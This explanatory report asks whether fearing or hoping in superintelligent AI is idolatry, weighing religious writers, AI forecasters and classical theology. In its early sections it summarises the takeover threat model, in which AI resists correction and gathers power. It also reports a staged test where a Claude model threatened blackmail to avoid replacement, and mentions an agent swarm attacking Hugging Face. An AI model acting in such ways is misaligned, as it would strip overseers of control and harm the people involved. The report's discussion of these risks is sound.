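# Is It Idolatry to Fear or Hope in AI as All-Powerful?

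## The dispute and how it arose

Religious writers disagree about how believers should respond to the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) may become powerful enough to destroy humanity, or to free it from disease and poverty. Some argue that people who fear such an AI and people who long for it make the same mistake, because both credit a made thing with power that belongs to God. This report calls that argument "the idolatry charge", using idolatry in the broad sense of giving something created what a religion reserves for God. Others reply that the charge gives believers a pious excuse for ignoring a danger that may be real. Most of these writers are Christians, and most of those are American, with a smaller British group.

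In September 2026, news outlets reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. In *Is AI the end of the world?*, an article for the British Christian charity CARE, Wells tells readers that the end will come "when, and only when, our heavenly Father determines", and that they need not fear an AI apocalypse. Wells's claim about who governs history does not obviously conflict with Hubinger's forecast about machines, and much of the dispute is over what, if anything, the claim implies about the forecast.

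Joseph Hutchinson, who is 74 and preaches to about 150 people at Gospel Light Baptist Church in Orangeburg, South Carolina, gave a sermon on AI because his congregation kept asking about it. "AI wants to be God," he told them. In roughly fifty years of preaching, he has seen nothing else cause as much anxiety, including wars and the economy, according to Mint's *AI has a god problem*, a Wall Street Journal column from October 2026.

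### The fear and the hope

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers who consider AI an existential risk argue roughly as follows. The leading companies are trying to build superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Engineers train such a system instead of writing its goals into it directly, and they have no dependable way to make sure that training produces the goals they want. If it produces different goals, the system has a reason to resist correction and gather power, even though nobody asked it to, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and has more resources. If the system also plans, persuades and hacks far better than people do, they may never get control back.

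An AI could cause harm without malice. Wells retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which an AI is given only the task of making as many paperclips as it can. It rewrites its own code to get better at the task, resists every attempt to stop it, and eventually turns all the material on earth into paperclips. Wells also describes a real safety test in which engineers let Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 model learn of an invented affair and then told it that it would be replaced. The model threatened to expose the affair. This staged test is evidence that the behaviour can occur, but much weaker evidence of how often it would occur outside the test.

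In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. He worries that AI could advance faster through this loop than people's ability to understand and control the resulting systems.

The argument's step about goals has support from people with commercial reasons to deny it. Hubinger wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He also said that current models are no extinction threat, so the case rests on systems that do not exist yet. The last step, from lost control to the death of everyone, is the hardest to describe in detail. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation set off the September alarm, conceded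 that he finds it very difficult to convey concrete scenarios, according to Antena 3's *„Dacă tot creați monstrul lui Frankenstein, opriți-vă*, a Romanian report that draws on the Guardian.

Several Christian scientists question the same step. John Wyatt, a research scientist with the AI Christian Partnership, said in Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* that talk of extinction "seems overblown", though he has little doubt that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems. David Watts, a biophysicist, argued in the same article that superintelligence could replace humanity only by way of robots, which run on electricity, and that rival machine factions would probably fight one another. His argument is less effective against the AI-assisted biological weapons that Amodei also warns of, since a pathogen kills without robots.

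The probabilities people cite are personal judgements, since there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate them. An essayist for The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical network, reports that AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of extinction in the coming decades at 10 to 20 percent. The essayist also quotes Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, who compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Wells mentions estimates of around 10 percent over thirty years and notes that many experts give much lower ones.

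The hopeful forecast is just as large. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, greatly speed up economic growth and bring about "a world of abundance". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has imagined a future in which the price of housing, education, food and clothing halves every two years. The hope that AI will end death has the least support in quotations. The Western Journal's *Christians Must Show Why AI Code Can Never Replace God's Creation*, a partisan commentary, cites the investor Peter Thiel's remark that he prefers to fight death, and Amodei's suggestion that AI-driven biology might double the human lifespan. Thiel's remark, as quoted there, does not mention AI, and doubling the human lifespan would not end death.

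The same person often holds both forecasts. In January 2023 Altman called the best case almost too good to imagine and the bad case "lights out for all of us". Amodei discusses the cures and the loss of control in consecutive paragraphs. Both forecasts assume that people can and soon may build something far more capable than themselves, so religious critics can make the same argument against both. Ng and the others whom the Gospel Coalition essayist calls scoffers reject that assumption, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

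### From the 2023 statement to the autumn of 2026

The best-known short version of the warning dates from 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a single sentence. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose companies were building such systems.

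Because of those signatures, religious writers could hardly dismiss the statement as the work of cranks, and Wells quotes it in full before he answers it. It is less clear how many congregations noticed it in 2023. Wells refers to events of 2025, so he wrote at least a year and a half after the statement, and in September 2026 the British newspaper Evangelicals Now still described Christians as "beginning to weigh in".

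Complaints about the religious tone of the debate also came from inside the industry. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) asked people to stop thinking about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way". He was referring to the peak of public worry in 2023 and 2024, when, in his view, some of the least sensible voices used the language of religion or science fiction and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He still considered the risks real, and the rest of the essay is about confronting them.

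In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and by September people in the industry were already uneasy. On Tuesday 8 September Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10 percent in a reply endorsing that post.

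Some Christians suspected that AI companies' caution was a sales pitch. Gavin Merrifield, General Secretary of Christians in Science, told Evangelicals Now that he was "a little cynical" about companies that became cautious just as their share prices looked shaky. That suspicion fits Coxon poorly. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* summarises an Axios interview in which he said he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He feared what the pressure to race would lead to next.

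Amodei published his call for a slower pace, not a halt, on Saturday 12 September. He gave two reasons, the speed-up from recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face attack. He warned that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted independent evaluators inside every leading company first. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits, followed by coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed the idea of slowing down. In Britain, 70 members of both houses of Parliament wanted the government to go further and seek an international ban on superintelligence.

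On 10 September, reporters asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. He replied, "No, I don't have any," according to Mason (2026), in *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*. He was concerned about losing to China. On 13 September he declared that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. The next day he wrote that AI "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX". The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reprints that post alongside a list of his investments in technology companies. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that by "hoax" the president meant the prediction that everyone would be dead in ten years.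 Trump based his case on economic growth, China and his own competence rather than on theology.

Vice President Vance made a religious complaint about AI and dismissed the fear of a takeover within the same month. On a Christian podcast in early September, he spoke of "weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*. His examples were a burial ceremony that people had held for a retired AI model and the use of AI for marital advice, which he called "kind of satanic". After Amodei's essay, he told the companies that if they really were building Frankenstein's monster, they should stop and give others the tools to defend themselves. He called their request for regulation a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). By the end of the month, after a White House meeting with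 technology leaders, he was saying that a takeover by machines like Skynet, the rogue computer of the *Terminator* films, is "just not gonna happen". IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* also records his view that careless developers and AI-assisted hacking are real problems. His spiritual complaint was about how people behave towards AI, and he treated whether AI could kill them as a separate question, mostly answering that it could not.

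Politics then moved faster than the "hoax" post had suggested. About two weeks later, the White House had an Accord on Super Intelligence and an arrangement with China for a hotline to report AI incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) credited the accord with advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators. He also outlined possible legislation, including speed limits on recursive self-improvement, but still called a full stop infeasible and undesirable. He rejected the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the size of the risk depends on what builders and governments choose to do. By then churches were also issuing statements, including an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV in May and a policy statement by the National Association of Evangelicals in October.

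### Three positions

Those who make the full idolatry charge say that fear of AI and hope in it are equally misplaced, which is known here as the symmetry claim. David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister at Durham University, came close to it when he told Evangelicals Now that the hype around AI runs from "companies seeking money to build a utopia, to media and politicians fearful of Armageddon". He traced the hype to a habit as old as the Tower of Babel, that of using technology to find security outside God. Not everyone who talks of idols goes so far. In *Religion And Rogue AI*, the blogger religionprof (2026) worries less that AI will rebel than that people will treat the work of their own hands as divine. That complaint leaves open whether fearing AI is a form of worship. The Christian Post's *AI will not have the final word over humanity* (2026) gives the final word to Jesus Christ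 and asks how Christians can capture the technology for God's glory.

The complacency objection is that all this leads believers to neglect a real danger. Conscientious believers who think fear of AI is a failure of faith will try to get rid of the fear, and may lose their motive for demanding safeguards along with it. Wells does not fit the objection well. He tells Christians not to fear an AI apocalypse, but in the same article he asks for guardrails on AI systems because sinful people build and use them. Hutchinson fits it better. He said that what he sees coming "doesn't scare me" because he is ready for the rapture (the taking up of believers to heaven), and he agrees with Trump that America should not slow down. But he gives China as his reason for not slowing down, and one interview is not enough to show whether his theology also influences that position.

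A third group accepts the charge of idolatry as a warning about attitudes but denies that it settles how dangerous AI is. A pastor may be right that a man has made an idol of his money, but that does not show whether the man's bank will fail. Jeffrey Bilbro, a Christian author whom Wells quotes, for example, says he does not know enough about computers to judge whether the doomsday scenarios are plausible, and makes a case about human virtue that does not depend on them.

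The separation may not be complete. Altman wrote in the autumn of 2026 that he was very uncomfortable with people who ascribe "religious force" to AI models or surrender their judgement to them, and he called this "a real safety issue". He had a chance to embarrass a rival, since the New York Times had just reported that Anthropic lobbied the Vatican over whether AI could be conscious. Whatever his motives, if the risk depends on human choices, as Amodei argues, then people who revere a system and stop checking it make the loss of control more likely.

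## What makes an attitude idolatrous

The broad definition of idolatry, which covers worship, trust, fear and status, combines several older definitions that disagree about who counts as an idolater. Someone who feels safe because of a bank balance is an idolater under a definition based on trust, but probably not under one based on acts of worship, such as bowing to a statue. A critic who calls fear of AI idolatrous therefore needs to explain which definition he is using, since some have little to do with fear.

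In *Idolatry*, the philosophers Halbertal and Margalit (1992) trace the concept from the Bible to modern politics. Batnitzky (2000) reports in *Idolatry and Representation* that they conclude it is a mistake to look for the concept's essential content, because it is too diverse. Four conceptions matter most for the argument about AI: worship of a creature, false belief about what is divine, betrayal of an exclusive relationship, and misplaced trust.

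### Worship of a creature

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas gives the narrowest definition in *Of Idolatry*, a question in his *Summa Theologiae*. He classes idolatry as a form of superstition, by which he means worship that goes beyond its proper bounds. This happens mainly when people offer divine worship to something that should not receive it. Only the uncreated God should, so offering it to any created thing is idolatry, with or without a statue. He explains that the word refers to idols because pagans usually worshipped created things through images.

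Aquinas distinguishes idolatry from heresy, which he defines as a false opinion. An idolater has a false belief too, but expresses it in worship. On this account, a man who wrongly thinks that the stars control the harvest becomes an idolater when he starts to worship them.

Respect is also different from worship. Aquinas writes that people should revere everyone above them, but that they owe God a special reverence, *latria* in Latin, that nobody else may receive. He compares the idolater to someone who gives royal honours to a person other than the true king. A subject can respect the king's judges and fear his soldiers without committing that crime.

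Outward acts of worship count as idolatry even when they are insincere. The Roman philosopher Seneca recommended joining in public worship for the sake of custom, and Aquinas condemns this as a kind of lie, because outward worship is a sign of inward worship.

Aquinas allows that awe can lead to idolatry. One cause he lists is excessive love, as when a grieving father makes an image of his dead son and comes to worship him. Another is ignorance of God, which led people to worship fire, wind and stars for their beauty or power. Someone overwhelmed by a machine's power could likewise come to worship it, but on Aquinas's definition they are not an idolater until they do.

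### False belief and betrayal

Maimonides, the twelfth-century Jewish philosopher and jurist, thought idolatry was mainly a sin of belief. According to Halbertal and Margalit, whom Wendy Doniger quotes in The New York Review of Books, he moved the focus of the concept from "the performance of alien rituals to the harboring of alien beliefs". He treated the worship of an idol as a symptom of a false belief. Because he thought that God has no body and no emotions, he considered even a Jew who took the Bible's talk of God's anger literally to be guilty of a kind of idolatry.

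His legal rules fit this emphasis. In Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Foreign Worship and Customs of the Nations.3*, a chapter of his code of Jewish law, a person who tells a brick "You are my god" is liable to the death penalty for accepting it as a god, even if he performs no ritual and retracts the statement at once.

An idolater can believe in God. In Maimonides's history of idolatry, people in the time of Enosh, Adam's grandson, honoured the stars because they thought God wanted them to, as a king wants his subjects to honour his servants. They "would not say that there is no other god except for this star", he writes in Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Sefer Madda, Hilkhot Avodah Zarah, 1:1*. A lecturer at Yeshivat Har Etzion, an Israeli religious college, explains that their mistake was to think that beings other than God deserve worship. Maimonides himself believed that the stars influence events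 on earth, according to a note in Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Foreign Worship and Customs of the Nations.1* that compares them to an axe in a woodcutter's hands. So he could believe that a created thing had enormous influence without committing idolatry, as long as he did not think it independent of God or worthy of worship.

An AI with goals of its own would not be much like an axe, but a king also has a will of his own, and believing that he can have someone killed is not idolatry.

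Krygier (2016), in *What Is Idolatry?*, objects that Maimonides made abstract theology central to a prohibition that had originally been about whom Israel should worship. Krygier points to Psalm 82, in which God stands among other gods and condemns them for judging unjustly. The psalmist seems to take their existence for granted and insists only that God is supreme. Halbertal and Margalit similarly argue that Jews originally differed from pagans over "who one is permitted to worship", not over what forces exist. If they are right, a believer can investigate how powerful an AI is without considering whether to worship it.

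The biblical prophets often describe idolatry as adultery. Israel is God's wife, and by worshipping other gods she deceives a husband who has a right to be jealous. Idolatry is also political rebellion, since Israel's unity depended on worshipping its one God. A writer in Renovatio, the journal of a Muslim college in California, connects the adultery comparison with a society held together by loyalty.

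A person can betray someone without holding any false belief. An adulterer usually knows who his wife is, but he betrays her by giving someone else what he promised to her alone. Marriage vows do not cover everything, so a woman who fears a burglar is not being unfaithful to her husband, though she would be if she moved in with the burglar for protection. Ezekiel made a similar accusation when he described alliances with Egypt and Assyria as adultery.

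### Misplaced trust

The German reformer Martin Luther defines a god as whatever a person expects every good thing from and runs to in every distress (Large Catechism, 1529, in the Book of Concord's *The Ten Commandments*). He writes that "the confidence and faith of the heart alone make both God and an idol."

Luther calls money the most common idol on earth. He says people feel secure when they have plenty of it and despair, as if they knew of no God, when they have none. Skill, power and friendship can become idols in the same way. Luther doesn't want people to give these things up, because God provides for them through creatures, just as God feeds infants through their mothers. He says people should use good things as a shoemaker uses a needle and awl, and then lay them aside.

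Luther's definition makes good sense of Colossians 3:5, where Paul calls greed idolatry, because under it a miser who looks to money for security really does have another god. Under Aquinas's definition, Paul must be drawing a comparison, since misers do not usually pray to their money.

Paul Tillich, a twentieth-century Protestant theologian, widened the definition again. In a passage that Batnitzky quotes, he defines idolatry as "the elevation of a preliminary concern to ultimacy", which means treating something that matters only partly or conditionally as though it mattered without limit. His best contemporary example was religious nationalism. Tillich's definition is about importance, while Luther's is about reliance, and an attitude can involve one without the other. For example, a man who devotes his life to ruining a rival gives the rival's downfall enormous importance but does not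 rely on the rival for anything.

This definition is so broad that it can apply to almost anything. Halbertal and Margalit note that people can give absolute value even to a football team. Batnitzky, writing about the German-Jewish philosopher Franz Rosenzweig, argues that from his point of view it is too easy to say that nobody should give finite things infinite significance, and that the concept loses its force as criticism. This seems right, since a critic could call nearly any strong attachment idolatrous, including a mother's attachment to her child, and nobody can see into another person's heart to check. Someone who makes the accusation in Tillich's sense should be able to point to conduct, such as duties the accused person has neglected or wrongs he has done for the sake of his idol.

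### How fear can be idolatrous

In his Small Catechism, Luther explains that the commandment against other gods means people should fear, love and trust God above all things. The words "above all things" allow lesser fears, such as a fear of plague, but a fear breaks the commandment when it is greater than the fear of God.

In the Large Catechism, Luther describes how fear can lead people to idolize those they turn to for protection. He complains that people who were afraid of fire chose St Lawrence as their helper, and that people who dreaded plague made vows to St Sebastian. He treats the saints as the idols in these examples and does not accuse anybody of making a god of fire or plague. A believer who followed this reasoning would ask whether people who fear AI trust their protectors, perhaps a government or engineers, as they should trust only God.

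The despondent man in Luther's passage on money is miserable because he lacks the thing he trusts. Dread of extinction might likewise show that someone has put all their trust in human civilisation. Civilisation would then be their idol, and AI would only be the threat to it.

A feared thing is itself an idol only if the fear is a form of homage. Isaiah 8:12-13 gives some support for thinking that fear can be homage. In the 730s BC the kings of Syria and northern Israel joined forces against Jerusalem, and its people were terrified. God tells Isaiah not to fear what the people fear, and to let the Lord of hosts be his fear and his dread. The passage does not deny that the armies could kill, but the people were wrong to give human enemies a dread that belonged to God. Isaiah does not call this idolatry, though, and he had already told the king of Judah that the attack would fail. A believer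 who applies these verses to AI has no equally specific prediction to rely on.

What people are prepared to do out of fear is probably a better measure of what they fear most than how afraid they feel. Someone who fears an army more than God will break God's commandments to escape the army. By that measure, a Christian researcher who loses sleep over AI but would not lie or kill to stop it still fears God more.

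The Talmudic rabbis Abaye and Rava disagreed about whether someone who worships an idol out of fear is liable. Abaye held that they are, and Rava held that they are liable only if they accepted the idol as a god. OU Torah's *Sanhedrin* summarises one of Abaye's arguments, which is that the Bible forbids worshipping someone like Haman, the Persian minister in the book of Esther, and people worshipped Haman out of fear.

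According to a note in Steinsaltz Center's *Sanhedrin 61a-b* (2017), later commentators disagreed about what such worshippers fear. Rashi thought they were afraid of the person urging them to worship. Maimonides thought they were afraid that the idol would harm them, and he exempted them from punishment unless they accepted it as a god. Menachem Meiri, a thirteenth-century Provençal scholar, found this very hard to accept, arguing that someone who worships an idol because he believes it can hurt him is in effect committing idolatry.

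Meiri comes closest to the view that fear of a thing's power can be idolatrous. But he and the others were arguing about people who had bowed, sacrificed or performed some other act of worship, not about someone who thinks an idol is dangerous and keeps away from it.

### An artefact that can do harm

In Jeremiah 10:5, Jeremiah compares wooden idols to a scarecrow in a cucumber field. They cannot speak or walk, and he tells Israel not to fear them because they can do neither harm nor good. That reason does not apply to AI systems that can do harm, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, though a believer may have other reasons to stay calm about them.

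Two verses later, in a line Maimonides also quotes, Jeremiah asks who would not fear God, the King of the nations. This is a separate reason not to fear idols, and it would hold even if they were powerful. But it concerns the reverence people owe to God, and someone can fear a dangerous thing without revering it, as an owner does when he pens an ox with a record of goring. Exodus, which also tells the story of the golden calf, requires him to pen such an ox and makes him answer for any death it causes.

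Chancey argues in *AI Is Impressive. But It's Not Transcendent* that an idol that could talk, see and reason would still be an idol, only a more seductive one. The trouble with idols was that they were created things, and cleverness would not change that. Aquinas held much the same view. In *Of Idolatry* he mentions images that produced certain effects through the power of demons, so that people thought they contained something godlike, and he still condemns worship of them. Chancey is right that no amount of ability would make an AI a proper object of worship, but his argument does not help a believer decide whether the machine is dangerous.

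### Four cases

The four conceptions differ in how they classify a golden statue, money, a nuclear weapon, and an AI system that someone fears but does not serve.

| Conception of idolatry | Golden statue that someone worships | Money that someone relies on for security | Nuclear weapon that someone fears | AI system that someone fears but does not serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worship of a creature | Yes | Only by comparison | No | No |
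| False belief about what is divine | Yes | Only if the owner thinks money has power apart from God | No | Only if the person credits it with divine power or status |
| Betrayal of an exclusive relationship | Yes | Yes, if money takes over the owner's loyalty to God | No | No |
| Misplaced trust or ultimate concern | Yes, if the worshipper trusts it | Yes, if the reliance is total | Not for fear alone | Not for fear alone |

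A Roman who sacrificed to a statue for the sake of custom, as Seneca advised, would be guilty of idolatry on Aquinas's account. Luther's definition would not obviously apply to him, because he would not have trusted the statue for anything. Someone who trusts in money, by contrast, performs no ritual and knows that coins are only coins, but Jesus warned in Matthew 6:24 that nobody can serve both God and money, as if money were a rival master.

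Nuclear weapons are the most useful comparison, because people made them and they can kill millions. Those who fear these weapons are right about what they can do, and usually neither serve nor trust them. Luther's definition is more relevant to a government that owns such weapons and feels safe because of them. Tillich's might apply to someone who lets dread of the bomb decide everything he does, although he would then be treating his own survival as ultimate.

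Fear of an AI system is mostly like fear of a bomb, except that some people expect a superintelligence to make plans and to understand and control nearly everything. If someone believes that it would also be beyond God's control, his fear includes the sort of false belief that troubled Maimonides. Merely overestimating what the machine can do is not enough, because that is an error about the machine and not about God, like overestimating the range of a missile.

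The verdict could also change if the frightened person began to serve a superintelligence, for example by helping to build it or obeying what he imagined to be its wishes, in the hope that it would spare him later. He would then be much closer to the people Abaye and Rava disagreed about, and Meiri would have had good grounds for calling him an idolater.

### Idols to destroy and idols to demote

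In *AI-dolatry*, Douglas Wilson, a Reformed pastor in Idaho, separates idols that believers must destroy from idols that they must put back in their proper place. A statue of Baal must be destroyed, just as God orders Gideon to pull down his father's altar to Baal in Judges 6. Money is an idol of the second kind. Paul calls greed idolatry, but Jesus still expects his followers to handle money (Luke 16:9), so repentance cannot mean getting rid of it. Wilson puts AI in the same group as money because AI has many lawful uses.

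He is nevertheless alarmed, mainly about worship. He asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to play the God of evangelical theology, and it did, at length and in biblical language. He expects some church to build a service around such a chatbot. His experiment is good evidence that a chatbot will play God on request, but it does not show how many churchgoers would pray to one.

Wilson's view that Christians should demote AI rather than destroy it is hard to reconcile with another part of the same essay. He predicts that the singularity, the point at which AI outgrows its makers, will turn out to be a lying spirit and demon-possessed. If he means that literally, it is unclear why Christians should not destroy it.

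His distinction also addresses temptation more than danger. Hardly anyone is tempted to pray to a nuclear weapon, and people who want to dismantle these weapons do so because they can destroy cities. Similarly, an AI system might have lawful uses and no worshippers and still be too dangerous to build. Luther's shoemaker can lay his awl aside whenever he likes, so demoting it depends entirely on his attitude. A superintelligence that resisted being switched off would stay in charge even if nobody trusted or revered it.

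## Whether forecasts about superintelligence describe a god

A machine that stays in charge against everyone's wishes sounds rather like a god, and people who make the charge of idolatry often assume that those who fear or long for such a machine see it as a god. Several prominent forecasters have described what they expect superintelligence to be able to do, so we can compare their descriptions with what theologians say about God.

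Jewish, Christian and Muslim theologians have mostly agreed on God's main attributes. He has unlimited power, knows everything and is perfectly good. He depends on nothing else for his existence, which theologians call aseity, and he alone deserves worship. Aquinas thought God can do anything that does not involve a contradiction. On this view, God could not make a square circle, but he could part a sea, because he made the laws of nature and they do not bind him.

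### What the forecasters expect

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, a definition that shaped much of the later debate. It sets a minimum but no upper limit. An AI could meet it and still make mistakes, lack information or stop working when the electricity fails.

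Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known pessimistic forecast in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By superintelligence they mean an AI smarter than any human and smarter than humanity collectively, and they mean the title literally. Sigal Samuel, who interviewed them for Vox, reports in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* that Yudkowsky has put the odds at 99.5 percent and that Soares puts them "above 95 percent". Soares compares the situation to being in a car heading for a cliff, where people would not discuss "gravity risk", and he objects to the word "risk" for the same reason.

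Odds like these show how confident the two men are, not how powerful they think the machine would be. A doctor can be 99 percent sure that an untreated infection will kill a patient without thinking bacteria are all-powerful.

In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares divide intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering events towards a goal. Their example of steering is the chess program Stockfish, which reaches checkmate whatever a human opponent tries "short of turning Stockfish off". They expect a superintelligence to predict and steer far better than people in the world at large, but write that "no finite mind can be perfectly efficient". The supplement's *Resources for Chapter 6* lists the objection that even a superintelligence cannot break the laws of physics among those the book answers, then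 discusses technologies that an advanced AI "might realistically develop", so their forecast requires better technology than people have but does not depend on miracles.

Yudkowsky has sometimes come closer to describing a mind that knows everything. A reader's comment on the newsletter Understanding AI quotes his 2008 claim that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps as only one hypothesis among others. The commenter believes that Yudkowsky overstates what intelligence can achieve by itself, which seems right. A machine might think of relativity that quickly, but three frames could not show that relativity was true, because Newton's theory fits them equally well. Even the machine Yudkowsky describes would have to learn by observation, which God, on the traditional account, does not need to do.

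In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on what AI might achieve if all goes well, Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It could work alone for days or weeks, using a computer as a remote worker does, and it could direct laboratory equipment and robots. Its owners could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

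He then lists five things that would hold this country back. Cells and animals develop at their own pace, so experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, and even an extremely powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. Laws, habits and governments slow things down. Finally, some things are physically impossible, such as travelling faster than light. Amodei expects AI to find ways round many of these limits over time, but he calls physical laws absolute.

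For these reasons he rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days. He writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He also rejects the opposite view, that minds better than ours would add very little.

Amodei may still be too cautious about how far AI will progress. A commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of his essay on the forum LessWrong, sees no argument in the essay that progress will stop at the level of the best humans. Amodei accepts in a footnote that AI will help to build better AI, but he expects the effect to be modest because factors other than intelligence will eventually limit it. By September 2026, he was worried enough about AI improving AI to call for a slower pace. If the commenter is right, later systems would get round more of the five limits, though not the speed of light.

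| Attribute of God | What Yudkowsky and Soares say about superintelligence | What Amodei says about powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited power | Enough to defeat and kill everyone, but no finite mind is perfectly efficient | Perhaps enough to take over the world, within physical and practical limits |
| All knowledge | Far better prediction than people manage | Better than the best experts in most fields, but sometimes short of data and unable to foresee chaotic systems |
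| Existence from itself | No: companies produce it by training, and it needs data centres | No: people train it, and it runs in a data centre |
| Goodness | Greater ability does not bring it | Possible, but developers have to work for it |
| Worthiness of worship | Not claimed | Not claimed, and he warns against religious language |

The forecasters differ most from believers over goodness. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that as an AI becomes more capable, its predictions become more accurate, but its goals don't automatically move towards what people think good. Good predictors tend to agree because events show who was right. Events don't correct goals in this way, so two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled and still want opposite things.

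The philosopher Gregory Kaebnick reaches a similar view in The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?*, starting from Plato's puzzle about whether things are good because God chooses them or God chooses them because they are good. Many believers reject the choice because they think God and goodness are inseparable. When Kaebnick puts AI in God's place, the puzzle disappears, since nothing would become good because an AI chose it, and he finds it easy to imagine an AI choosing something bad. Most Christians who trust God do so partly because they believe he is good, but someone who accepts what Kaebnick or Yudkowsky and Soares say about AI has no comparable reason to trust a superintelligence.

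Critics could answer that a god need not be almighty or good. Zeus did not create the world, other gods tricked him, and he feared that a son would overthrow him. The prophets who attacked idols were mostly attacking lesser gods like him. Every idol falls short of the God of Aquinas, so forecasters cannot defend themselves by saying that their machine does too.

This answer is fair, but it weakens the charge in another way. If "godlike" means only "much more powerful than people", believing that something has godlike power need not be a religious mistake. An asteroid could kill everyone too, and Maimonides credited the stars with great influence without worshipping them. Critics who use the word in this weaker sense still have to show that the people they accuse revere AI, or trust it as believers trust God.

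### People who do speak of a god

Some people describe future AI in terms usually reserved for a god. Kaebnick discusses a founder of AGI House, a shared home for software developers who look forward to human-level AI. The founder told a New York Times reporter that AI will do the things that many religions say their gods could do, and called it "something analogous to the Second Coming". Kaebnick worries that people who see AI this way are unlikely to ask for safety rules before it arrives.

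A former Google engineer went further in 2015 by founding a church for the worship of AI, which he registered with the US tax authorities, according to Arc's *The Deep Spiritual History of AI*. Sincere worship there would count as idolatry even on Aquinas's narrow definition. But one church is very little evidence of what the thousands of people who build AI systems believe.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil hopes that AI will bring back his dead father. He has 50 boxes of his father's letters, bills, music and other papers. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a book chapter with the same title as Amodei's essay, describes a plan in which an AI would send tiny robots to collect DNA from around the grave, send more into Kurzweil's brain to recover his memories, and combine the results. Jews, Christians and Muslims traditionally expect God alone to raise the dead, so the hope is close to a religious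 one. But Kurzweil's AI would work from evidence, and it would have to guess any fact about his father that no paper, bone or living memory had preserved.

Other hopes concern people who are still alive. Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* quotes Altman as saying, "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud", alongside the claim by Google co-founder Larry Page that if people let digital minds be free, the outcome is "almost certain to be good". Page's view fits the idolatry charge better than Altman's does, because Altman only assumes that a technology will do something, while Page would have people give up control in the expectation that the minds they release will turn out well. Page does not say that anyone should worship these minds, but his confidence could still count as idolatry under Luther's definition, which depends on where a person looks for every good thing.

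Much of the talk about gods comes from people describing someone else. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, said of others in his industry that "it's almost as if they think they're creating God or something". He was promoting his own company's AI at the time, according to Value the Markets' *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI*. That gave him a reason to make his rivals sound deluded, but it does not show he was wrong about them.

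Writers have used Amodei as an example of religious language about AI, although he objects to such language. A report in the National Catholic Reporter uses his 2024 essay to illustrate the belief that a technological apocalypse will usher in a new age of human evolution. *Machina Deus*, a post on the blog Continuations, quotes his phrase "transcendent beauty" and concludes, in the blogger's own words, that he wants nothing short of "the creation of AI gods". In the 2024 essay, Amodei complains about AI leaders who talk as if they were going to create the new world single-handedly, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thinks it is dangerous to see practical technological goals "in essentially religious terms".

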